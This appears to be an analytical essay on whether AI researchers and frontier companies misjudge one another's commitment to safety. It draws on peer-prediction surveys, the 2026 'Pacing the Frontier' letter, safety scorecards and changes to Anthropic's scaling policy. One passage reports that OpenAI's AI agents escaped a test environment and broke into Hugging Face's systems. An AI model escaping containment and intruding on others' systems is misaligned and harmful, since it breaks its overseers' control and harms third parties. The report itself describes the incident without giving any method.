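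The loud-voices explanation is weak because it can account for almost anything. Michael and colleagues use it to explain why respondents underestimated their peers' optimism about the field's impact, which assumes that pessimists were more vocal. Yet they also suggest that critics of the field's scientific standards may be less likely to speak up in public. Both could be true, since the topics differ, but nobody measured how vocal each side was.

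A third possibility is that researchers underestimate their colleagues' interest in interdisciplinary work because they see few papers of this kind. Michael and colleagues suggest that many people would like such work to succeed but few know how to get useful results from it. If so, anyone who judged the field by its papers would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone cared, much as an observer of the fraternity votes in Katz's survey would have misread the students' opinions.

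Researchers can also misjudge the field by generalizing from their own colleagues. Releasing an easily misused system was unethical according to 74% of women but 53% of men. Someone on a mostly male team who assumes that the field resembles it would probably underestimate how many researchers hold this view.

### Individuals did worse than the group

In the preprint of their paper, Michael and colleagues also report how far individual predictions were from the truth, grouped by respondents' confidence. The average error was largest among the completely confident, at 20.9 points, and smallest among the slightly confident, at 18.5 points.

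Completely confident respondents showed no sign of predicting their colleagues' views better than others did, even though they skipped 11% of the predictions, compared with 5% for the slightly confident, and so had more chance to avoid questions they found difficult. There is too little evidence to conclude that confidence makes people worse at predicting, because only 5% of respondents, or about 16 people, were completely confident, and their error differed significantly from that of only one other group.

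Someone who picked the correct band for all 32 statements would still have been about 5 points out on average, because the true share is rarely at the band's midpoint. Someone who ticked 40–60% every time would have been less than 17 points out. If Michael and colleagues used the same midpoints to calculate individual errors, even the best of their five confidence groups did worse, on average, than someone who always ticked the middle band. The comparison is slightly unfair because respondents could skip predictions, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers know their field well.

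The group's average prediction was more accurate, missing by 12 points, because individual errors partly cancelled out. But a researcher deciding whether to speak up about a risky release has to rely on her own guess rather than the group's average, and so do the colleagues who might support her.

The published averages also combine the guesses of people who agreed with a statement and those who didn't, so they can't show whether there was false consensus.

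### An academic sample from before ChatGPT

Of the 327 respondents, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association. Only 3% of respondents lived in China and 1% in India, compared with 9% and 5% of members. Michael and colleagues noticed the lack of Chinese respondents while the survey was running and tried to recruit more through WeChat and personal emails, with little success. Twitter was the largest source of respondents. There, 37% had heard about the survey, and about three quarters used Twitter to follow the field.

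Michael and colleagues decided against reweighting the answers to correct for the sample's skew. They had too few respondents from Asia to represent the region, and the few they had may have been unusual. They argue that a sample with many Twitter users is still useful because much of the field's public debate took place on Twitter. That is reasonable, but if Twitter users hear more from outspoken people, the respondents may misjudge their colleagues more than researchers in general do.

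The make-up of the sample affects the "true" shares as well as the predictions. Respondents predicted that 61% would agree that private firms have too much influence over the field, but 77% did. Agreement was 82% among academics and 58% in industry, and Michael and colleagues suspect that some respondents pictured a field with more industry researchers than the sample contained. That can't fully explain the gap, because with those two rates the overall share would fall to 61% only if about one researcher in eight was an academic. On interdisciplinary work, even a field made up entirely of industry researchers would exceed the prediction of 53%, because 68% of industry respondents agreed.

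Bias in who responds is a bigger threat to the findings that researchers predict their colleagues' views well. If people who think an AI catastrophe is plausible were twice as likely to take the survey as those who don't, their true share of the field would be about 22%, not 36%. The average prediction of 37% would then greatly overestimate colleagues' concern.

The survey's date matters most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the survey closed, and the public argument over AI risk then grew enormously. When Michael and colleagues published the final paper in 2023, they were already wondering how far opinions on scaling and AGI had moved. The 2022 results can't show whether researchers now know more about one another's views on risk, because far more of them have stated theirs, or whether the argument has made the most extreme positions look more common than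 they are.

### Guessing what peers think about AI consciousness

Newer surveys have asked experts to predict their peers' answers about how soon AI systems might have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. This topic is very different from safety commitment, but the predictions show whether experts judge their peers more accurately in a smaller field or when they are rewarded for accuracy.

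In February and March 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 people how likely it was that "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. Participants also predicted the median answer of their own expert group, and their pay depended partly on how accurate this prediction was. Michael and colleagues had offered their respondents only a donation to charity, which did not depend on their answers.

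| Group | Actual median | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers (18) | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts (18) | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics (20) | 35% | 33.2% |
| Professional forecasters (7) | 15% | 30.4% |

The digital minds researchers guessed 8.5 points too low, but with so few people that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The AI research and policy experts guessed 18 points too low, which is much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.01). The philosophers and scientists were almost exactly right. The forecasters guessed twice the true figure, though there were only seven of them.

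The predictions ranged only from about 30% to 42%, while the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%. Participants seem to have had a rough idea of what experts in general would say without knowing how their own group differed. If so, the philosophers and scientists did well partly because their group's median happened to be close to what everyone was guessing.

Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the low guesses. Participants may have believed they had insights that their peers lacked, or thought their peers too conservative. Experts who expect digital minds soon may also keep quiet for fear of looking unserious, which would make their view seem rarer than it is. The survey may also have attracted people who find digital minds plausible, since Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups. In that case, a participant who correctly judged the wider profession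 would have guessed too low for the people who took the survey.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger survey, conducted in May 2024 with 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Here the error went the other way. Some of the researchers gave a probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034. Their mean answer was 34% and the median was 25%, but their mean guess for the AI research community was 44%. They overestimated the American public's answer even more, guessing 53% when the public's mean was 36%.

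The survey asked other researchers instead for the year by which the probability would reach 50%. Dreksler and colleagues report that these researchers estimated their own group's timeline accurately. Whether researchers misjudged their peers thus depended on whether they had to name a probability or a year. A possible reason is that 50% is a tempting answer for anyone unsure of a probability, and there is no equivalent default for years. However, respondents to the question about years couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts less reliable.

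The figures from the two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the surveys asked about different years and Caviola and Saad counted only systems with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a human's. But AI experts underestimated their peers' answers in one survey and overestimated them in the other, which is evidence against a general tendency among AI researchers to think their peers more sceptical, or more excitable, than they are.

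### From opinions to commitment

Of the 32 statements in the NLP survey, the one about interdisciplinary work is the most similar in form to AI Impacts' question about safety research, since both are about giving something more priority than it has now. Large majorities were in favour (82% for interdisciplinary work and, in 2024, 72% for safety research), and agreeing didn't commit respondents to anything in either case. Yet respondents to the NLP survey guessed that only 53% of their colleagues wanted more interdisciplinary work. If researchers also judge support for safety research by how much of it they see colleagues doing, they will greatly underestimate it.

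This is a conjecture from a single statement. The results on misuse, catastrophe and AGI point the other way, since researchers' estimates of their colleagues' views on those topics were close to correct. How well researchers predict an opinion may depend on whether they hear colleagues discuss it. They can learn that colleagues worry about AGI by listening to them argue about it, but people who want somewhat more money or time for safety research may never mention it, because that opinion is less exciting.

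Researchers predicted their colleagues' opinions, not their actions. In 2022, 59% of respondents said it was unethical to release an easily misused system, but Michael and colleagues didn't ask whether they would refuse to work on one or object if their employer released it. A researcher who correctly guessed the 59% could still greatly overestimate how many colleagues would oppose a particular launch.

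The predictions also concerned whole fields or professions. About 72 of the NLP respondents worked in industry, at firms of every kind. No published survey seems to have asked staff at frontier developers how many of their colleagues would support a delay for safety testing, and then asked those colleagues whether they would. Engineers at these companies hear their colleagues' opinions every day, which gives them an advantage over academics guessing about 6,000 people they have mostly never met. But colleagues who know that a delay would cost the company money have a reason not to say they want one, and if they keep quiet, working with them won't make an engineer's guess more accurate.

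## What do AI developers believe about rival companies?

Judging by what AI developers have told researchers and the public, few think people at rival companies are indifferent to danger. Many think competition will keep those companies racing anyway, and some say the same of their own employer. Engineers at frontier companies can ask their colleagues whether they would support a delay, but to guess whether a rival would delay too, they have only public statements, gossip and the rival's latest releases.

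### Trust ratings from 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 2019 survey in which 68% of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. The researchers also asked respondents how much they would trust an organisation to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests if it were in a position to strongly influence the technology. Each respondent rated five organisations, chosen at random from a longer list, on a scale of 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal).

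Respondents trusted scientific bodies most, giving both non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations average scores above 2. The European Union averaged 1.98, the Partnership on AI (a consortium of tech companies, academics and civil society groups) 1.89, and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents had moderate trust in most Western tech companies, and OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the most trusted. They trusted Facebook least of the American companies, and they trusted the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba significantly less than any American company except Facebook. Respondents who worked in the United States gave the American military 0.73, about half the American public's score of 1.56.

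These ratings can't be right or wrong in the way that a guess of 40% can, because nobody knows how much trust Google deserved in 2019. The question was also much broader than safety, so someone might have given Facebook a low rating over privacy and still expected it to test a dangerous model carefully. And the most trusted organisations, as Zhang and colleagues remark, play a fairly small part in developing AI, which matters because it is easier to trust an organisation that has never had to choose between a safety test and a lead over its competitors.

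The industry has changed a great deal since the survey. OpenAI had announced its move from a non-profit to a "capped-profit" company only six months earlier, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

One result may be less out of date. Respondents who took their first degree in China trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than those who took theirs in the United States, and they saw less difference between the two. Since both groups rated the same companies, either at least one group misjudged how Chinese and Western companies compare, or the groups had different ideas of what serving the public means. In both cases, the ratings depended on respondents' backgrounds as well as on the companies' conduct.

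### What researchers expected of companies in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviews were about AI systems that could do AI research. The standard questions didn't mention rival companies, but participants often brought them up.

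Interviewers asked participants what a company would do with a model that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such a model to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. The most common argument for release, raised in ten, was also about competition. Companies need revenue and investors, and some participants thought that no company could afford to hold a model back while others were selling theirs. A start-up founder said that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Researchers who made opposite predictions therefore often agreed about what drives the companies, and nobody seems to have expected a company to ignore its rivals.

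The prediction of secrecy has since proved partly correct. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model, more powerful than the company's newest release, GPT-6 Astra, had produced a mathematical proof. But this doesn't confirm the motive, since a company can also hold back a model because it is dangerous or unfinished.

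If companies do hide their best models, they will find it harder to judge one another. One participant called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor" because it leaves outsiders with less information. Another, who worked at a frontier developer, thought verifying that companies kept to agreed limits on AI that improves itself would be "a nightmare". A company that can't see what its rival is doing may feel safer assuming the rival is ahead.

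Company staff and academics also gave their views of each other in the interviews. Every interviewee at a frontier developer reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. One said they were impressed by how openly their company's leaders raised the risks, and found it ironic that academics seemed "less clued in than many people in the general public". A PhD student partly agreed and doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all. The more sceptical participants said that frontier developers have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they answer to investors.

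The praise for leaders who talk openly about risk came from their own staff. Staff hear these conversations inside their own company, but they mainly see a rival's products and announcements. If they judge each company by what they hear or see of it, they will tend to think the rival is less committed to safety, even when the two are equally committed. This is only a plausible guess, because Field and colleagues did not ask participants to rate other companies' concern about risk.

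The sample was small and far from random. Field et al. invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Participants said that their colleagues generally shared their views, which Field et al. take as a sign that the answers reflect institutional positions. But these beliefs about colleagues' views are untested, and people often overestimate how many others agree with them.

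### More than a thousand signatures

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might therefore need the option to delay this acceleration. But every company and country, they wrote, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to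 develop those tools.

The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said he had talked to many of them and "they don't want a pause". Some said so themselves in comments published with the letter. One Anthropic employee wrote that the current pace wasn't yet dangerous, and a Google researcher thought that a badly designed attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good.

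By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,224 a day later and had reached 1,324 when the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

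In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reproduces Andrew Trask's comparison of the number of signatures on the first evening with the number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

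The percentages are rough. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that figure presumably covers only its AI staff, but some of the Google signatories worked in other departments. The staff totals also include people in sales or recruitment. thezvi thinks a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

### What the signatures revealed

Several signatories hoped that the letter would change what people at different companies believed about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An opinion is common knowledge when everyone holds it, everyone knows that everyone holds it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies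 saw that the others also wanted to slow down. He was assuming that they already agreed without knowing it, which would be a case of pluralistic ignorance.

He may be right, but the letter can't show it, because nobody recorded how many signatures staff had expected. Some outside observers were surprised. thezvi called the letter strong evidence that support was "stronger than we thought", and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, became more optimistic largely because of it. But neither had publicly predicted the number of signatures, and employees who talked to colleagues every day may have been less surprised.

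The signatures are also weak evidence of what people who didn't sign believe. Non-signers may have disagreed, missed the letter, disliked its wording or wanted to stay out of public arguments. About 29% of Anthropic's staff supported the letter if one supporter in three signed, but 78% did if only one in eight signed. An employee who had guessed 30% beforehand could not tell from the list whether that was about right or far too low. For the same reason, the table can't show that Anthropic's staff are three times as concerned as OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff may have been more likely to hear about the letter, or more comfortable signing it because their chief executive had.

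Many of them risked fairly little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In 2018, by contrast, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against their own company's work on a military project. Still, almost a quarter of those who signed on the first day in 2026 withheld their names. Their reasons are unknown, but some may not have felt safe signing publicly, despite the endorsements.

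Even two people who both signed can't be sure they agree. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, complained that "emerging risks" could refer to this summer's hacking incidents or to machines replacing humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, since it let more people sign. That is probably true, but the ambiguity also made each signature less informative. An engineer at OpenAI now knows that hundreds of people at Anthropic want the option of slowing down, but doesn't know what would lead them to use it.

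The signatories mainly supported joint action, which people can favour whether or not they would trust a rival. Companies prefer mutual care to mutual rushing in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so staff could sign whichever game they thought their companies were in. The letter is therefore as compatible with the more hopeful assurance game as with the "classic prisoner's dilemma" that Axios describes. The signatures should reassure a company in an assurance game, because they make its rival more likely to reciprocate. They change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma until someone can enforce an agreement, because rushing is better for each company whatever its rival does.

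### What the company heads said in September

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic became public in September, had signed the July letter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI over the previous three years. He thought that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, but he also believed that Anthropic was "trying its best".

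Coxon's experience of both companies gives his opinion some weight, but people who resign in protest are unusual. Someone who had moved between the same two companies and found both responsible would have had little reason to say so publicly.

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same permissions as its internal risk assessors, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. He wrote that further steps would need coordination across the industry. This gives some idea of how far he trusted his competitors, since he was willing to open Anthropic to inspection without waiting for them but not to commit it to a slower pace alone.

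Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the two disagreed about antitrust law. Amodei wanted waivers because the law might stop competitors from coordinating, while Altman wrote on 13 September that companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. Elon Musk, who leads the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that development needs to slow down.

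How much should such replies change a competitor's mind? Suppose Anthropic thought there was an even chance that OpenAI was truly willing to slow down if others did. Suppose also that a willing OpenAI would publicly agree with the essay 95% of the time, and an unwilling one 80% of the time, because agreeing costs little and looks good. After hearing Altman agree, Anthropic should raise its estimate only from 50% to

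(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%.

If an unwilling company would make the statement only 20% of the time, the estimate would rise to 83%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the promise about evaluators matters more than the agreement in principle. A company with something to hide has good reason not to give outsiders a company badge and laptop. The promise has not yet been fulfilled, and whether companies keep such promises is a separate question.

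A speaker's position in the race also affects how much weight their support for a slowdown deserves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay critical of Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely but points out that Anthropic is winning it. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, did not doubt Amodei's sincerity but thought his proposals would also be good for his business. On this reasoning, support from a company that is behind should count for more, because a slowdown would take away its chance to catch up. Musk's endorsement might be an example, but Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

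Staff and leaders can give different impressions of the same company. Olson names Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google as the four companies that endorsed a potential pause in September. Meta isn't among them, although its chief scientist and dozens of its employees had signed the July letter. SpaceX is on the list, although thezvi had found its AI staff conspicuously missing from that letter. An observer would therefore have trusted Meta more than SpaceX based on employees' signatures, but less based on leaders' statements. Neither measure shows what the companies would do if a pause began to cost them money.

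Some in the industry also distrust potential outside evaluators. Anthropic has suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for this role. According to Olson, industry sceptics say that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic make it unacceptable to competitors.

### Beliefs about Chinese developers

Many Americans who hope for restraint at home expect none from China, and even people who trust rival American companies may distrust Chinese ones. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Olson describes a general expectation that China would be unlikely to join any voluntary slowdown. Among those who signed the July letter, Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate but feared that an arms race with China would push governments into taking terrible risks. His colleague Dylan Moore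 wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced.

Others were more hopeful. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote in his comment on the letter that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety, though he gave no details. Scientists from China and the West have also met for a series of International Dialogues on AI Safety. In their statement from Beijing, they declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is stricter than anything in the July letter. But these scientists can't commit Chinese companies to the statement, just as the July signatories couldn't commit Google to their letter.

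A professor at a Chinese university told Field and colleagues that Chinese companies were "very application oriented" and "just want to use AI to make some money". Chinese social media users who discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, thought it impossible or years away. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, Chinese companies may not be racing towards self-improving AI, and American companies would be racing partly against an imagined competitor. However, a company that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to slow down for it, so Bessent could be right that China won't pause and wrong about the reason.

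Bessent also said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". People who see defeat that way need much more trust in a rival before they will risk being careful. In the assurance game between companies A and B, being careful was the better choice if the chance that the rival would be careful too was above 2/3. If being careful alone is worth −10 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92%. Better information about Chinese intentions might raise an American official's estimate of the chance that China will be careful from 30% to 80%, and the official would still want to race. The argument over China is therefore partly about how bad it would be to lose, which no survey of Chinese researchers could settle.

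### Is the distrust a mistake?

Developers would probably be too suspicious if they thought that people at rival companies didn't care about the dangers, because so many of those people, including chief scientists, have publicly asked for a way to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company, including his own, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

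It is more reasonable to suspect that a rival will keep racing despite its worries. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote in his comment on the letter that most industry leaders think things could go terribly wrong, yet competition makes all the companies minimise their work on catastrophic risks. This prediction about conduct could be correct even if every employee of every rival wanted to slow down. The signatories in effect confirmed it when they wrote that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone. The companies' finances also support it. Olson reported in mid-September that Anthropic expected to file within days for a stock market listing that would raise $100 billion, and investors who pay that much will expect growth.

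Still, companies that say they can't slow down alone may be making excuses, and the claim is too strong if taken literally. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training, which no treaty required. Pausing after an embarrassing accident is much easier to justify to investors than giving up a lead as a precaution, but it shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone.

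Watching rivals race can't settle the matter either, because a company might race out of fear or out of ambition. Chang Sun of OpenAI worried in a comment on the letter that companies and countries would all go at full speed because each feared the others. If fear is the main cause, each company's speed confirms the others' suspicions, and a reliable way to verify that everyone had slowed down might be enough to end the race. If companies are mainly racing for the prize, verification would reveal violations but not prevent them, so an agreement would also need penalties. The experts Nolan cites think the companies want a government-backed arrangement that would verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules, which would help in either case.

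The reward for rushing alone may also be growing. One former frontier researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed feared that automated AI research would create a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first company to achieve it would control the field permanently. In the assurance game above, rushing alone was worth 3, and a company needed to be 67% sure that its rival would be careful before being careful itself. If rushing alone is worth 3.5, it needs to be 80% sure, and if it is worth 3.9, 95% sure. Above 4, it should rush however much it trusts its rival. A company that is 75% sure should therefore be careful when rushing alone is worth 3 but rush when it is worth 3.5, even if its opinion of its rival hasn't changed.

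## Do AI companies act as their safety promises say?

Judging by what the companies publish, the leading AI companies have each kept at least 60% of the promises they made to the White House in 2023, while the other signatories have kept less than half on average. Four of the leaders have since weakened or dropped a much more demanding promise to stop work unilaterally if a model came too close to being dangerous. But OpenAI twice paused training and then shelved a planned release in August and September 2026, so a rival who assumed it would never slow down would also have been wrong.

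A company's conduct is good evidence of its commitment to safety only when being careful requires a sacrifice. Few safety promises have been tested this way yet, so much of the evidence comes from scorecards, which cover many companies but mostly reward steps that require little sacrifice.

### Nine companies, no grade above C+

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses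 a threshold. Some indicators concern conduct, such as whether outside experts test a model before release, and others concern benchmark results or the quality of a written policy.

Most of the evidence was already public, but the staff also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) did not, although xAI had answered the previous survey.

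Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, on the American scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0). They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ | B+ |
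| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D− |

The experts compared companies with an absolute standard of good practice, not with what each company had promised, so a company can get a low grade without breaking a promise. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

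The experts compared what companies say with what they do most directly on whistleblowing. They thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. The Future of Life Institute also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

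Openness helps a company's grade. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that publishes little, and no company got a lower grade for information sharing than it got overall. But openness alone doesn't explain who leads. Averaging the letter grades for the five domains other than information sharing gives Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI 2.0 and Google DeepMind 1.8, the same order as before. This calculation doesn't remove the effect of openness entirely, since the experts can't give credit for safety tests they don't know about.

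The grades allow a rough check on some older beliefs about companies. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, machine learning researchers trusted OpenAI and DeepMind more than Facebook or Alibaba, and the index ranks these companies in the same order. This is mildly reassuring about researchers' judgement, but the experts may have been influenced by the same reputations. The comparison with China is especially weak because Chinese developers must follow binding national rules, which the institute thinks may partly explain why they make few voluntary promises.

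### Thirty questions about the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested directly whether companies kept their promises. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do, and protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model.

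Much of the wording in the commitments was too vague to check, so Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from them and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company advances AI safety research. A company got a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence for a yes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, took the top six places with at least 60% each, so the other ten companies averaged at most about 47%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, which may be partly because they had more time. Apple signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

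Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got nothing at all. But a zero here could mean that a company has poor security or that it doesn't describe its security in public, for which it may have good reasons. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Suppose that 70% of companies with good protection publish nothing about it, compared with 95% of companies with poor protection. Someone who thought a company equally likely to belong to either group should respond to a zero by lowering the chance of good protection from 50% to

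0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 42%.

That is a small change for what looks like a very poor score. The promise also hardly applied to some signatories, because they develop few models of their own.

High scores can also mislead, because almost any large AI company can point to some safety research that it might have done without promising anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the public record leaves unclear whether the promises led to the work, and recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers to guess these scores. But a researcher who believed that companies ignore voluntary promises would have underestimated the highest-scoring companies, while one who believed that signatories generally keep them would have overestimated the rest.

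At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies pledged to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. The Future of Life Institute includes this pledge as one of its 37 indicators, so it affects companies' grades only slightly. It is simpler to check whether a company has published a framework. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not. The institute says those four got a little credit just for signing safety commitments, which one expert dismissed as "generic".

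A published framework can still be weak. The experts found that companies rarely stated thresholds in numbers, so outsiders often can't tell what result would oblige a company to act. They also noted that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. A company with no such procedure can keep its promise to have a framework and never have to change its plans.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

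Companies give up far more by keeping a promise to stop development than by keeping a promise to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have written their expectations about rivals into their policies.

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 24 February, contains no such commitment. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore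 gave up the promise because of a forecast about its rivals, which it said had not yet come true but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term refers roughly to AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

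Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or just secretive. Strong evidence about every competitor is hard to get because small doubts about each one add up, as in the earlier example with four rivals. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic has since softened this slightly. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This is a statement of intent, and the company could still decide to continue after considering a pause.

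The change may not mean that Anthropic was never very committed. Semafor reported that one of its executives defended the change by arguing that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, a think tank whose initial reaction was "rather negative", points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also introduced regular public reports on the overall risk from its models. And it changed its policy openly, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers more honest than silently breaking a commitment later.

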